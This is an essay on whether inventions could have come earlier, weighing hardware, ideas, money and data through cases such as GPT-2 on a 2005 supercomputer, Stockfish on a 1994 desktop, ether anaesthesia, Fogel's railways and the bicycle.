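# Could a technology have arrived decades earlier? Testing whether hardware, ideas or money held an invention back

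## The question and the claims that raise it

Historians of technology sometimes ask whether people could have made an invention earlier, and if so, what held them back. They have long asked this about bicycles and steam engines. Two claims about computers raise the same question for artificial intelligence (AI).

One claim concerns GPT-2, a text-writing program that the company OpenAI announced in February 2019. The blogger Dynomight argues that in 2005 BlueGene/L, a supercomputer that IBM built for an American nuclear weapons laboratory, could have produced GPT-2 within weeks.

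The other concerns chess. IBM needed Deep Blue, a machine with 480 purpose-made chess chips, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, an online post from August 2020, an ordinary 1994 desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level if it had run Stockfish 8, a modern chess program.

Dynomight's claim rests on a calculation and the chess claim on a simulation of a slow machine run on a fast one, so neither has been demonstrated. If they are right, the machines existed years before anyone used them for these purposes, and something else was missing.

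### Chess programs, neural networks and FLOPs

Chess programs like Deep Blue and Stockfish 8 choose their moves by searching. From the current position, the program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on for as many steps as time allows. It scores the position at the end of each line of play with a formula that counts such things as the pieces left on each side, then picks the move that leads to the best score against the opponent's best replies. A typical position has thirty-odd legal moves, so the number of positions becomes enormous after a few steps. A faster machine can examine more of them, while a better program chooses stronger moves after examining the same number, mostly by abandoning hopeless lines early and scoring positions more accurately.

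GPT-2 works differently, because nobody wrote down rules for producing good English. It is a neural network, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model made of connected nodes in layers that learns patterns by adjusting the connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training sets the weights. A computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. One difference between the two claims is that the chess claim is about running a finished program on an old machine, while the GPT-2 claim is about training a network, which takes far more computation than running it.

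A language model is a neural network that learns from text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages to predict each word from all the words before it. Such a model can also write, by adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. OpenAI found that GPT-2 could write coherently for a page or more, and that it had also learned to translate and summarise a little from this training. But only about half its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote of fires burning under water.

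Both jobs consist of arithmetic, which for neural networks is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. A FLOP is one addition, multiplication or similar operation on decimal numbers. Researchers measure the work of training a model in FLOPs and the speed of a machine in FLOPs per second, so dividing the work by the speed gives the time the job would take at full speed. Dynomight's claim is based on a calculation of this kind.

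### Four causes of lateness

When an invention came later than it might have, a lack of hardware, ideas or money was usually the reason. For AI, a lack of data is a fourth possible reason.

Hardware covers the machines, parts and materials an invention needs. The airplane is the standard example. In *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a May 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok notes that no engine produced enough power for its weight until about 1880. He puts the earliest feasible date for powered flight in the late 1880s, only a little before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

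"Ideas" here means the knowledge of what to build and how. Tabarrok's list of inventions very far behind their time includes the stethoscope, which in its simplest form is a tube that a doctor holds against a patient's chest. Physicians already had tubes and patients with bad lungs, but they hadn't thought of using a tube this way.

Money here means anyone's willingness to pay for developing an invention or for buying the product. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, discusses the wheeled suitcase in his Roots of Progress essay *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (2022). He doesn't find its late arrival mysterious, because the market was a niche and niches attract few inventors. In the GPT-2 story, the money had been spent, but for a different purpose. BlueGene/L cost $290 million, and its owners had bought it for work on nuclear weapons.

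Some inventions, unlike the suitcase, need data, the examples from which a program learns. An email filter cannot learn to recognise junk until users have marked many messages as junk, however fast the computer or clever the method. GPT-2 needed millions of decent web pages, which OpenAI found by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and other users had approved. Reddit opened only in 2005. For similar reasons, a reader of Dynomight's essay doubted that anyone could have assembled enough text that year. The objection is fair, because a calculation of machine time does not address it.

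An invention can be delayed without any of these causes. Crawford points out that even when an invention is possible and people would buy it, someone must still get the idea, find the time, try things and discard most of them. He is not surprised by a wait of many years for a recent invention, or of several decades for one in the eighteenth or nineteenth century. By that standard, the gap between 2005 and 2019 is not obviously abnormal, and the three years between the desktop computer of 1994 and Deep Blue's victory hardly count as a delay.

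### Hardware overhang

Both claims describe a situation in which the hardware is good enough but the method is missing. AI researchers call this a hardware overhang, or sometimes a compute overhang ("compute" means computing power), but they disagree on the definition. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a future situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when somebody develops the software, so the first such system could quickly become a large number of them. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* gives a definition closer to the historical cases, in which new algorithms (procedures for doing a computation) exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones. For a question about the past, the useful definition of a hardware overhang is a period in which existing hardware would suffice for a capability but the methods to use it are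 missing. A capability is a stated thing that a technology can do at a stated level.

The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* objects to the whole notion and urges people to define the term or drop it. It argues that with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough for human-level AI, so saying that "sufficient hardware exists" is uninformative unless the speaker specifies the methods. One reader replied that it is still meaningful and important to ask whether the field is only one or a few easily found insights away from achieving human-level AI with much less computing power.

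I think both are right about different things, and the objection still applies in part to the historical claims. Those claims specify the methods used, those of GPT-2 in one case and Stockfish 8 in the other, but they don't cover whether people in 2005 or 1994 could easily have found those methods.

### Why the causes are hard to tell apart

Why did nobody train GPT-2 in 2005? Dynomight considers two obvious replies, that nobody had invented the methods and that the laboratory with the machine did not care about AI. Both are true, but Dynomight does not accept them as answers, because they leave open why nobody had invented the methods and why nobody was building giant computers for language.

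The causes overlap when traced back far enough, because a shortage of hardware can cause a shortage of ideas. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), researchers have to run experiments to develop better algorithms and to check that they work, and experiments use computing power. A field without enough computing power for those experiments will look from outside as if it has run out of ideas.

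A shortage of ideas can in turn keep money away. Dynomight describes the history of language models as a loop. Cheaper computing let people try models that needed more of it, and the promising results attracted researchers, whose ideas improved the results and attracted investment in more computing. The essay contrasts this with the moon landing, which the United States committed to in 1961 knowing the physics of getting there and sure that it wanted to go. Around 2000 nobody knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the result would be, so a funder could reasonably have declined to spend $290 million on trying.

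Hardware also affects how good an idea looks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared two neural network designs for language, the older LSTM and the transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies GPT-2. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a lenient standard of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, which takes more computation. The networks tested had at most 29 million parameters, against GPT-2's 1.5 billion, so applying the result to larger ones is extrapolation. If the pattern holds, a researcher who had come up with the transformer but had only a weak computer would have seen much less reason to be excited about it.

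Hardware may also affect which ideas researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that people may have developed algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up their computing. If computing power had stood still, they might have found other algorithms, better suited to small machines.

Older technologies raise the same problem. Crawford was for a while surprised that navies did not signal with flags until the late 1700s, since the technique is simple and admirals would have wanted it badly. The delay seemed to come from a missing idea. An essay by Anton Howes then persuaded him that it came, at least in large part, from missing hardware, because ships first had to carry telescopes before anyone could make out the details of a distant flag.

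An experimenter with several suspected causes would change one at a time and repeat the trial, but nobody can rerun 2005 with a spare BlueGene/L for researchers to use. The two opening claims are based on a substitute for that experiment, applying the later method to the old hardware. This shows only what the hardware allowed. It doesn't show how long the people of the time, who had the hardware or could have bought it, would have taken to find the method.

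### Who asks, and why

Economic historians ask whether an invention could have come earlier because the answer bears on why economies grow. For most of history, economies did not grow, or not for long. The economic historian Joel Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel memorial prize in economics for work on what changed. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025), he showed that innovations can follow one another in a self-sustaining way only if people know why something works as well as that it works, and that before the industrial revolution they often did not know why. An invention that came late for no apparent reason is a test of the claim that this knowledge was the missing input.

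People disagree about how common such inventions are. Tabarrok reports that the writer Brian Potter used Claude, an AI model, to estimate how early a wide range of inventions could have come, and found that most could not have come much earlier. An AI model's estimate of what was feasible in 1850 deserves some caution. But if the finding holds, inventions that could have come much earlier, like the stethoscope, are exceptions, and a claim that GPT-2 was fourteen years late is somewhat unlikely before we look at the evidence for it.

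AI researchers have a more practical reason. They want to know whether further progress will depend on chips or on ideas, and most of their evidence comes from the past. Governments may try to hold back dangerous uses of AI by controlling who gets computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* explains that better algorithms weaken these controls by reducing the computing power a dangerous system needs, but that the controls also slow the search for better algorithms if that search itself takes computing power.

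The same uncertainty applies to AI systems that might do AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a deliberately extreme model in which a better algorithm helps only while there is enough computing power to use it. Without more computers, capabilities eventually level off, however many new algorithms the automated researchers produce. If better algorithms alone can keep raising capabilities, a limited supply of chips need not stop progress.

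In 2012 three researchers trained AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs, on two graphics cards in five to six days, and its results were a breakthrough for the field. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* asks what they could have done with the largest training run possible on 2012 hardware.

### The order of the steps

The question "could GPT-2 have existed in 2005?" has no answer until one specifies the capability, the date and what people of the time are assumed to know. The next step is to find which necessary part or piece of knowledge arrived last. If a modern method can run on an old machine, or on a faithful imitation of one, running it is the most direct way to settle the hardware question. Otherwise, one has to calculate how long the job would have taken and what it would have cost.

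The next questions are who would have paid for the invention and whether people at the time could have come up with the idea. Thought experiments about survivors rebuilding technology after a collapse help with the second question, because survivors may remember that something is possible but not how to do it. We can use these tools to examine the history of neural networks and language models from 1957 to 2020, and then look at attempts to measure how much of AI's progress came from hardware, algorithms and spending.

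## Stating the question so that it has an answer

In the 1840s surgeons began to operate on patients made unconscious with ether vapour. Whether they could have done so earlier depends on five choices: the capability and its level, the date, whose equipment counts, what people of the time are assumed to know, and which other facts stay as they were. Changing any one of these choices can change the answer from yes to no.

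### Five choices, applied to ether

Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, thinks surgery under ether could have begun a century earlier than it did. By his account, chemists first made ether in 1540, and manufacturers produced it as a solvent from the eighteenth century. In 1799 the chemist Humphry Davy suggested that surgeons might use nitrous oxide, a gas that dulls pain, and in 1818 an anonymous note in a scientific journal mentioned that ether had a similar effect. But nobody used ether in surgery until 1842, when Crawford Long of Georgia removed a diseased toe from an enslaved boy. The practice spread after 1846, when the dentist William Morton publicised it.

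An earlier arrival is plausible if the capability is keeping a patient unconscious while a surgeon removes a toe. If it is operating deep inside the body and having most patients survive, ether alone would not have been enough, because wounds often became infected and doctors did not accept germ theory until later in the nineteenth century.

The answer also depends on the date and on whose equipment counts. In 1500 the answer is no, because no chemist had made ether. In 1600 a skilled chemist could have made a flask of it for one operation, but an ordinary surgeon probably couldn't have bought any until manufacturers began to sell it. Similarly, the chess claim assumes a desktop computer, while the GPT-2 claim assumes a supercomputer.

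The answer depends most on what knowledge we assume people had. A surgeon in 1600 who had been told that ether vapour puts people to sleep and that they wake up again could have used it without understanding it, as surgeons did in the 1840s. Given that hint, anaesthesia was possible from 1540 and came three centuries late. But a surgeon who knew only what others knew in 1600 had no reason to try ether, then a chemist's curiosity, on a patient. If we count from the note of 1818, which a well-read surgeon might have seen, the delay is 24 years.

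The last choice is what to hold fixed. Mokyr asks whether anaesthesia could have begun in China, where doctors relied on herbal medicines and many people used opium, so the idea of dulling the senses with a drug was familiar. One explanation for its absence is that surgery was rare there. If surgery stays rare in the imagined China, people have little reason to look for an anaesthetic. If painless operations can make patients more willing to have surgery, the answer could be yes. Mokyr is not satisfied with assuming that surgery stays rare, and he has some evidence that patients would have accepted more of it. When the American missionary Peter Parker opened a clinic in Canton in 1835, thousands of cataract patients came.

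### Mokyr's sets of techniques

A technique can be missing at a given date for several reasons, which Mokyr separates by sorting techniques into mostly nested sets.

| Set | A technique belongs to it at a given date if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined | somebody has thought of it, whether or not it can work | human flight in the Renaissance |
| Potential | it is possible and within the technical means of the age, whether or not anybody has thought of it | the wheelbarrow, just before its invention |
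| Feasible | it is both potential and imagined, so that people can write out full instructions for it | Drebbel's submarine of 1620 |
| Realizable | people can also carry out the instructions on a useful scale and at an affordable price | early radio transmitters that used an electric arc |
| Actual | people choose it and use it | ether in surgery from the 1840s |

Mokyr cites wheelbarrows and spectacles, both medieval inventions, as techniques that some societies had the means to make long before anybody thought of them. People adopted them eagerly once they saw them. He puts barbed wire and anaesthesia in the same group.

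The submarine shows the gap between feasible and realizable. In 1620 the Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel built a prototype out of greased leather, following a description that an English writer had published in 1578, but Mokyr sees no chance of a practical submarine before electric power and the internal combustion engine. Blaise Pascal and Gottfried Leibniz designed calculating machines in the seventeenth century, but engineers of the time could not make the parts well enough for such machines to be practical. A technique can also be feasible but not realizable because a crucial ingredient is missing, as when a country knows exactly how to build an atomic bomb but has no plutonium.

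By the end of the First World War engineers had three workable ways of sending a continuous radio signal, including the arc transmitter and the vacuum tube. The industry settled on the vacuum tube, but Mokyr sees no obvious technical reason why it could not have built on the arc instead.

The sets correspond roughly to the causes of lateness. If a technique is outside the potential set, hardware or basic knowledge is missing. If it is potential but nobody has imagined it, the idea is missing, and a hardware overhang consists of such techniques. If it is realizable but nobody uses it, the cause is price, taste or politics. The boundary between feasible and realizable fits these causes less neatly, because Mokyr's definition of realizable includes both the skill to make a thing and a price that people can pay.

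It can be hard to decide where a real technique belongs. Mokyr describes spectacles as something that people could have made earlier but hadn't thought of, but elsewhere in the paper he argues that they depended on the science of optics. They appeared in the 1280s, about 15 years after scholars translated the *Optics* of the Arab scientist Alhazen into Latin, and he doubts that this was a coincidence. If he is right, Europeans may not have been able to make spectacles in 1200, even though they had glass.

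Mokyr treats flight as infeasible until it was achieved in 1903, whereas Tabarrok dates its feasibility to the late 1880s, based on engine power. If a technique becomes feasible only when somebody succeeds with it, no invention can be late. To ask whether an invention was late, we therefore have to date feasibility as Tabarrok does, from when its ingredients were available.

### The chance of a technique

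An invention can belong to the set of possible techniques and still be unlikely, so Mokyr also treats invention as a matter of probability. A technique depends on what he calls useful knowledge, meaning awareness of regularities in nature that people can exploit. This is broader than science, since it includes a farmer's knowledge that manure improves a crop as well as the discovery that condensing steam leaves a vacuum, which the first steam engines relied on.

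Write T for a technique and K₁, K₂ and so on for the different states that useful knowledge might have reached. The chance of the technique is then a sum over all those states:

P(T) = P(T | K₁) × P(K₁) + P(T | K₂) × P(K₂) + …

P(K₁) is the chance that knowledge reaches state K₁, and P(T | K₁) is the chance that somebody invents the technique if it does. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a society has a 10 percent chance of developing a good theory of lenses, a 90 percent chance of making spectacles if it does, and a 1 percent chance of discovering them by accident if it doesn't. The overall chance of spectacles is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 10 percent, even though they are very likely once the theory exists.

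Two historians can thus disagree about whether an invention was bound to happen because they start from different states of knowledge. Mokyr thinks the rise of Western technology was rather improbable from the standpoint of 1400 and much less improbable from that of 1800. When several people make the same invention independently, he concludes that it was likely given what they all knew, not that it was inevitable.

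His figure for long chains follows from the same reasoning. If each step in the growth of knowledge has a 95 percent chance of following from the one before, a chain of ten steps has a 60 percent chance (0.95^10). The internal combustion engine that Nikolaus Otto built in 1876 looks likely given the physics of the mid-nineteenth century, but much less likely given only what the medieval scholar Roger Bacon knew.

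However, that multiplication gives the chance of only one route to a capability, and there may be several. The electromagnetic telegraph depended on Hans Christian Oersted's discovery in 1819 that an electric current moves a compass needle. Without it, Mokyr thinks, inventors could have made a telegraph that used the chemical effects of current. Even without batteries, France had the semaphore, a line of visual signalling stations that in good conditions could send a signal from Paris to Toulon in 12 minutes, when a rider took two days. So a capability defined as "sending news across France within an hour" was much more likely to arrive than one defined as "Morse's telegraph", which needed every step in a long series to succeed.

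Mokyr also notes that such probabilities make sense only over a stretch of time, and then sets the complication aside. Anyone who says an invention came late has to deal with it, because they are making a claim about how long people should have had to wait. Suppose that after 1818 there was a 10 percent chance each year that some surgeon would try ether. The chance of still waiting 24 years later would be about 8 percent, so the delay would be surprising. If the yearly chance was 1 percent, the chance of still waiting would be about 79 percent, and the delay would need no special explanation. Nobody knows the true yearly chance, but anyone who calls ether anesthesia late is assuming it was closer to 10 percent than to 1.

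### Rules for changing the past

A claim that people could have done something earlier is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different. Nobody can check such a statement directly, so scholars have tried to agree on what makes one reasonable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed the best-known rules in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Virmajoki (2020) examines these rules one by one in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*.

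A counterfactual should meet six criteria. First, the researcher should state exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow. Second, the principles that connect the two should be compatible with each other and with the change. Third, the change should disturb as few well-established facts as possible. Fourth, the connecting principles should agree with established theory, and fifth, with established statistical findings. Sixth, the researcher should work out what else those principles imply and compare that with real events.

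The rule about changing as little as possible excludes stories in which Napoleon has missiles. Virmajoki accepts it as practical advice, since a wild change leaves nothing real to compare the result with, but denies that it always applies. If a large change in one thing would have altered another, that tells us something about causes even if the change could never have happened. For example, running a modern chess program on a 1994 desktop tests what the hardware could do, even though the program, like Napoleon's missiles, comes from the future.

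How the change comes about can matter as much as its size. Virmajoki asks what he would have eaten for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have had bread. If he had not gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. He therefore imagines that the oatmeal disappears and everything else stays the same. This answers the question about oatmeal, but such a morning was unlikely to occur.

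### Fogel's America without railways

The best-known counterfactual in economic history concerns railways. In the 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 if nobody had invented them. National Review describes his reasoning. Freight would have moved by canal, river and wagon. Wagons were so expensive that farming would have paid only within about forty miles of navigable water. When Fogel drew a band of that width around the rivers and the canals of 1890, including abandoned ones, it covered 76 percent of the farmland then in use. He concluded that by 1890 railways had raised output per head by only a few percent, according to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?*

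That result depends on what we assume about the rest of the economy without railways. Fogel had to assume how prices and productivity in water transport would have developed without trains, and he assumed a competitive market. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux* reports that the economist Thomas Holmes criticised this assumption. If canal companies with no rivals had charged more or made fewer improvements, the country would have lost more than Fogel calculated. Swisher's *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, which covers 1830 to 1861, changes another assumption by letting profit-seeking firms decide where to build canals in a country without railways.

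The largest revision comes from Hornbeck and Rotemberg. Their *Railroads and Manufacturing* puts the loss without railways at 25 percent, about nine times the 2.7 percent it gives as Fogel's figure, and at 22 percent even with a network of additional canals. Fogel estimated how much more it would have cost to move freight by other means. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also let manufacturing respond, since railways gave factories access to more distant customers, and they found that productivity rose with that access. The Becker Friedman Institute adds that much of the gain came through growth in the national population. The estimated loss is therefore smaller if the imagined America of 1890 keeps its real population than if its population shrinks without the railways.

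The philosopher Jon Elster raised another objection, about logic. Fogel had supported his case by suggesting that without railways Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. Elster replied that this needs a theory of innovation, presumably one in which a strong need brings forth an invention, and that such a theory should apply to railways as well. If need could have produced cars fifty years early, it should also have produced railways, which contradicts Fogel's premise that there were none. Tetlock and Belkin use the case to show that the principles behind a counterfactual must be compatible with its premise, though they add that Elster did not show Fogel to be wrong. Fogel's calculation based on canals and wagons does not depend on an early engine.

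Virmajoki thinks that Elster's standard is too strict. When we ask what would have happened if a car had hit a wall at 40 kilometres an hour instead of 100, we suppose that the driver chose to go slower, and we keep the laws of physics. In the same way, we can simply suppose that railways never existed and apply our theory of innovation to everything that follows. This works even if the theory rules out the change we suppose. A bacterial colony that doubles every hour from 1,000 cannot contain 8,000 cells after two hours, but we know that if it did, it would contain 16,000 an hour later.

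This reply works for measuring what railways contributed, because the reason for their absence doesn't matter there. It works less well for predicting what inventors would have done instead. If Congress had banned railways and enforced the ban for sixty years, inventors might have turned to road engines, or the same Congress might have banned those too. The outcome depends on why Congress banned railways, which is the oatmeal problem again.

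Claims about late inventions can run into Elster's objection too. With more money and talent, programmers might have written a program as strong as Stockfish 8 by 1994, but the same money and talent would probably also have produced faster chess machines, and IBM or a rival might have beaten Kasparov sooner by speed alone. The 1994 desktop would then no longer be the interesting machine. The narrower claim that the desktop could have run the program well enough avoids the objection because it doesn't depend on a theory of invention.

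### Hindsight and the evidence of the time

Hindsight affects all of these judgements. Mokyr points out that the techniques people went on to use seem more plausible than the others because we know they were used. His examples from 2001 are the airship and the electric car, which people dismissed as never having had a chance of success. Electric cars have since sold in the millions, so their dismissal reflected the market in 2001 more than any engineering limit. Hindsight also makes missing ideas look obvious. To someone who knows about ether, three centuries of surgery without it look like negligence, because nobody remembers the many other substances that a curious surgeon might have tried in vain.

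One remedy is to rely on what people at the time wrote and built. Schatzberg (2014), in *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, says there is "no such thing as counterfactual history". He means that a story about what would have happened after an imagined change is historical fiction, which takes a kind of imagination that most historians don't have. He also doubts that counterfactual work on technology differs much from what historians were already doing in the 1980s and 1990s, when they studied designs that competed with the eventual winners.

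Yet Schatzberg defends counterfactual reasoning itself. To say that one event caused another implies that the second would not have happened without the first, so historians rely on counterfactuals whenever they explain why something happened. Some counterfactuals can be judged true or false. Fogel and his colleague Stanley Engerman, for example, gave strong evidence that American slavery would have remained profitable without the Civil War, which counts against some historians' claim that it would have died out. Schatzberg thinks such reasoning is especially useful for technology, because people tend to assume that machines could have developed in only one way.

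Schatzberg's own research on aircraft shows the kind of evidence he wants. By the mid-1930s, designers of high-performance military aircraft had switched from wood to metal. A few dissenters kept working with wood and new synthetic glues, published their results in trade journals, and had moulded plywood prototypes by 1937. When aluminium ran short early in the Second World War, the British company de Havilland built the Mosquito, one of the war's most successful combat aircraft, largely from wood. Schatzberg infers that manufacturers could have used wood much more widely, especially if governments had paid for more research, and that they preferred metal partly because it stood for progress. His inference goes beyond what happened, but it only extends work that was already under way.

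By this standard, the case for earlier anaesthesia is good from 1799, when Davy made his suggestion, and weak for the centuries before. Schatzberg says evidence of alternatives usually turns up when historians look for it, though it doesn't always survive. But all his examples are techniques that somebody had imagined and others passed over. A technique that nobody imagined leaves no prototypes or dissenters, so a historian has to argue from the materials people had and the need they presumably felt, with little evidence to correct for hindsight.

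## Dating the last prerequisite

If nobody had imagined a technique, the case that it came late depends on when its materials, tools and necessary knowledge became available. Tabarrok calls ideas that people could have had much sooner "ideas behind their time". On Marginal Revolution he contrasts them with ideas ahead of their time, like Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, and with ideas that were in the air, like the telephone, which more than one inventor reached at about the same time. His 2010 examples of ideas behind their time were experimental economics, randomised clinical trials and a film effect in which the camera seems to circle a frozen scene. He adds that some of these ideas turn out, on closer study, to have needed something that arrived only later.

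Randomised trials show how easy it is to miss a prerequisite. Innovations for Poverty Action's *RCTs* (2010) quotes a passage in which Tabarrok imagines Aristotle or one of his students recommending randomisation and testing. The Greeks could have drawn lots to decide which patients got a remedy, then counted the recoveries. But if 12 of 20 treated patients and 9 of 20 untreated ones had recovered, a Greek doctor could not have calculated how often luck alone produces such a difference, because mathematicians worked out probability theory only from the seventeenth century. A remedy that saved nearly everyone would have stood out without any theory, so whether trials came two thousand years late depends on how small an effect we want them to detect.

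### The procedure

A prerequisite is a material, part, process or piece of knowledge without which nobody can build the capability. The procedure is to list every prerequisite, find the date at which each became available, and take the latest date as the earliest possible arrival. Subtracting that from the actual date gives the wait:

wait = actual date − max(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the dates of the prerequisites, and max picks the latest of them.

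Étienne Fortier-Dubois gives the hourglass as a simple example in the magazine Asterisk. It uses the same principle as the water clock, which the Egyptians had at least 3,500 years ago, and it needs blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago. The earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338. If blown glass was the last prerequisite, the hourglass arrived about 1,300 years after it became possible. If it also needed something later, such as a reliable way of making an even neck between the two bulbs, the delay was shorter.

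Adding an item to the list can make the latest date later but never earlier, so an incomplete list can make an invention look more overdue than it was. Listing something unnecessary can make it look less overdue. A part is not a prerequisite if designers could have used an older substitute. If several designs would have worked, we have to find the latest prerequisite date for each and keep the earliest of those dates.

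Even when the list of prerequisites is complete, their dates are open to argument. The Soviet scientist Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in 1927, two American companies reinvented it in 1962, and Hewlett-Packard built the first practical displays with it in 1968. For any product that needs such diodes, the date of this prerequisite can vary by 41 years, depending on which event counts.

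Some parts also arrived later than they could have. John Dunlop introduced the inflatable tyre in 1888. If we use 1888 as the date of the last prerequisite for the bicycle with inflatable tyres, the wait is zero by construction. But the tyre needed vulcanised rubber, which dates from 1839, and perhaps little else that was new. The right date is when the tyre could first have existed, so we have to apply the same procedure to each part and, in turn, to its own parts.

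Knowledge is especially hard to date in this way. If GPT-2 required the transformer, a network design published in 2017, it could have arrived at most two years earlier. But if researchers could have devised the transformer much earlier, its publication date doesn't limit how early GPT-2 was possible, and we have to ask what they would have needed to devise it.

The last prerequisite to arrive may also have mattered less than it seems. Suppose a machine needs one part from 1880 and another from 1885. The later part is the binding constraint, meaning the missing input whose earlier arrival alone would have brought the capability sooner. But even if that part had arrived fifty years early, the machine would have come only five years sooner, because inventors would still have needed the 1880 part.

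### Crawford's standard of proof

Overlooking a prerequisite can only make an invention seem possible earlier than it was, so a claim that something could have come earlier needs stronger evidence than a glance at its main parts. In his Roots of Progress essay *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, Crawford writes that anyone who makes such a claim has to examine every part, material and manufacturing process and rule each one out as the thing that was missing. The resulting device also has to be powerful, cheap and reliable enough to use.

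According to an analysis Crawford cites, James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque, or turning force, than the small ball Hero of Alexandria described, which spins as steam escapes from it. Some people believe, because of Hero's ball, that the Romans could have had steam power. Crawford had suspected a large difference before he looked it up, because Thomas Newcomen and Watt were clever, worked hard on the problem and built large, complicated piston engines, which would be strange if a simple spinning ball could have done the work.

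That inference is reasonable for steam engines but would be wrong for some other inventions. Weavers passed the shuttle through the threads by hand for some five thousand years, and millions of skilled people missed a way to mechanise the movement. John Kay did it in 1733, using what the historian Anton Howes describes as some wood and some string. The difference may be that Newcomen and Watt were looking for a better engine, while most weavers weren't looking for a better way to weave.

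Crawford also describes what would prove the opposite, that an invention could not have come before some date. His example is the electronic computer, for which the military had a strong motive and engineers had already built slower machines that worked. The Harvard Mark I, which used electromagnetic relays, was probably not much faster than a person with a mechanical calculator. ENIAC, which John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert completed in 1945, used vacuum tubes, glass devices that switch or amplify a current without moving parts, and multiplied more than 2,000 times faster than the Mark I. Since the tubes account for the difference, Crawford is confident that nobody could have built a computer before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907.

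Crawford is less sure about the years after 1907. ENIAC had over 17,000 tubes, and its engineers worried about reliability. If tubes lasted a hypothetical 10,000 hours on average, one would fail about every 35 minutes. Early tubes may have been too fragile for such a machine. But some of the engineers said that failures troubled them less than they had feared, especially if they left the tubes switched on, and Crawford knows of no failed attempt to build an electronic computer from worse tubes. He allows that after 1907 an insight may have been the only thing missing. In that case the wait was up to 38 years, though claiming the full 38 would require showing that the tubes of 1907 were good enough.

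Long delays surprise Crawford most when the invention would obviously have transformed a major industry, so he finds the flying shuttle and the cotton gin more puzzling than the bicycle.

### The bicycle

Crawford (2019), in *Why did we wait so long for the bicycle?*, asks why a simple mechanical device that did not depend on science took its modern form only in the 1880s. People had wanted human-powered vehicles long before then. In the early 1400s the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a four-wheeled carriage that the driver would move by pulling on a loop of rope. In 1696 the mathematician Jacques Ozanam published a design in which one person steered while another stepped on treadles. Inventors built several such carriages in the eighteenth century, and one reached six miles an hour in 1774. Crawford presumes they failed because they were too large and heavy.

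Karl von Drais, a forest official in the German state of Baden, also began with four-wheeled carriages, in 1813. In 1817 he tried a two-wheeled machine for a single rider, who sat on a wooden frame and pushed off the ground with his feet. Drais reached 12 miles an hour on it. It became a fad in 1818 and 1819 and then disappeared, apparently because riders risked injury and annoyed pedestrians.

The next advance was pedals, which French makers were fitting by the 1860s. They fixed the pedals directly to the front wheel, so one turn of the pedals gave one turn of the wheel. On a wheel 70 centimetres across, that moves the rider 2.2 metres. A modern bicycle turns its wheel about three times for each turn of the pedals and covers 6.6 metres. Without gears, the only way to go farther with each turn was to enlarge the wheel, and covering 6.6 metres would have taken one 2.1 metres across. From about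 1870 makers built the penny-farthing with as large a front wheel as they could, but it could pitch the rider over the front when it stopped suddenly. John Starley's safety bicycle of 1885 connected the pedals to the wheel with a chain instead of fixing them to it.

| Part | When it appeared | Machine that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden frame, iron tyres | antiquity | Drais's two-wheeler, 1817 |
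| Brass bearings | uncertain | apparently Drais's two-wheeler |
| Pedals | 1860s at the latest, with claims back to 1839 | French machines of the 1860s |
| Wire-spoked wheels, solid rubber tyres | in use by about 1870 (vulcanised rubber dates from 1839) | penny-farthing |
| Crank and chain | 1885 in a commercial success | safety bicycle |
| Inflatable tyres | 1888 | safety bicycle |

If the capability is rolling on two wheels faster than a person walks, wood and iron seem to be enough, so the machine would have been possible in Roman times. But Crawford had described Drais's machine as wood and iron until Nick Szabo told him that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology that may have been essential for reducing friction. Crawford's list of late inventions on The Roots of Progress mentions only "brass bearings", which could mean plain sleeves. A brass sleeve around an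 axle is a simple casting, but a ball bearing needs a set of small balls of almost exactly the same size. The machine could still have been built in Roman times if Drais used sleeves, or if a greased iron axle would have been enough, but Crawford doesn't establish either.

If the capability is a fast, safe bicycle that people will buy in quantity, the chain looks like the last prerequisite. Crawford thinks it plausible that nobody could make small, light chains and gears of consistent quality at an acceptable price until metalworking improved, and that belts or levers would not have worked instead. Inventors tried treadles and levers on safety bicycles from the 1870s, if not earlier, and the first commercially successful model had a chain. This somewhat supports his view, but he doesn't say when good enough chains became affordable, and the procedure requires that date.

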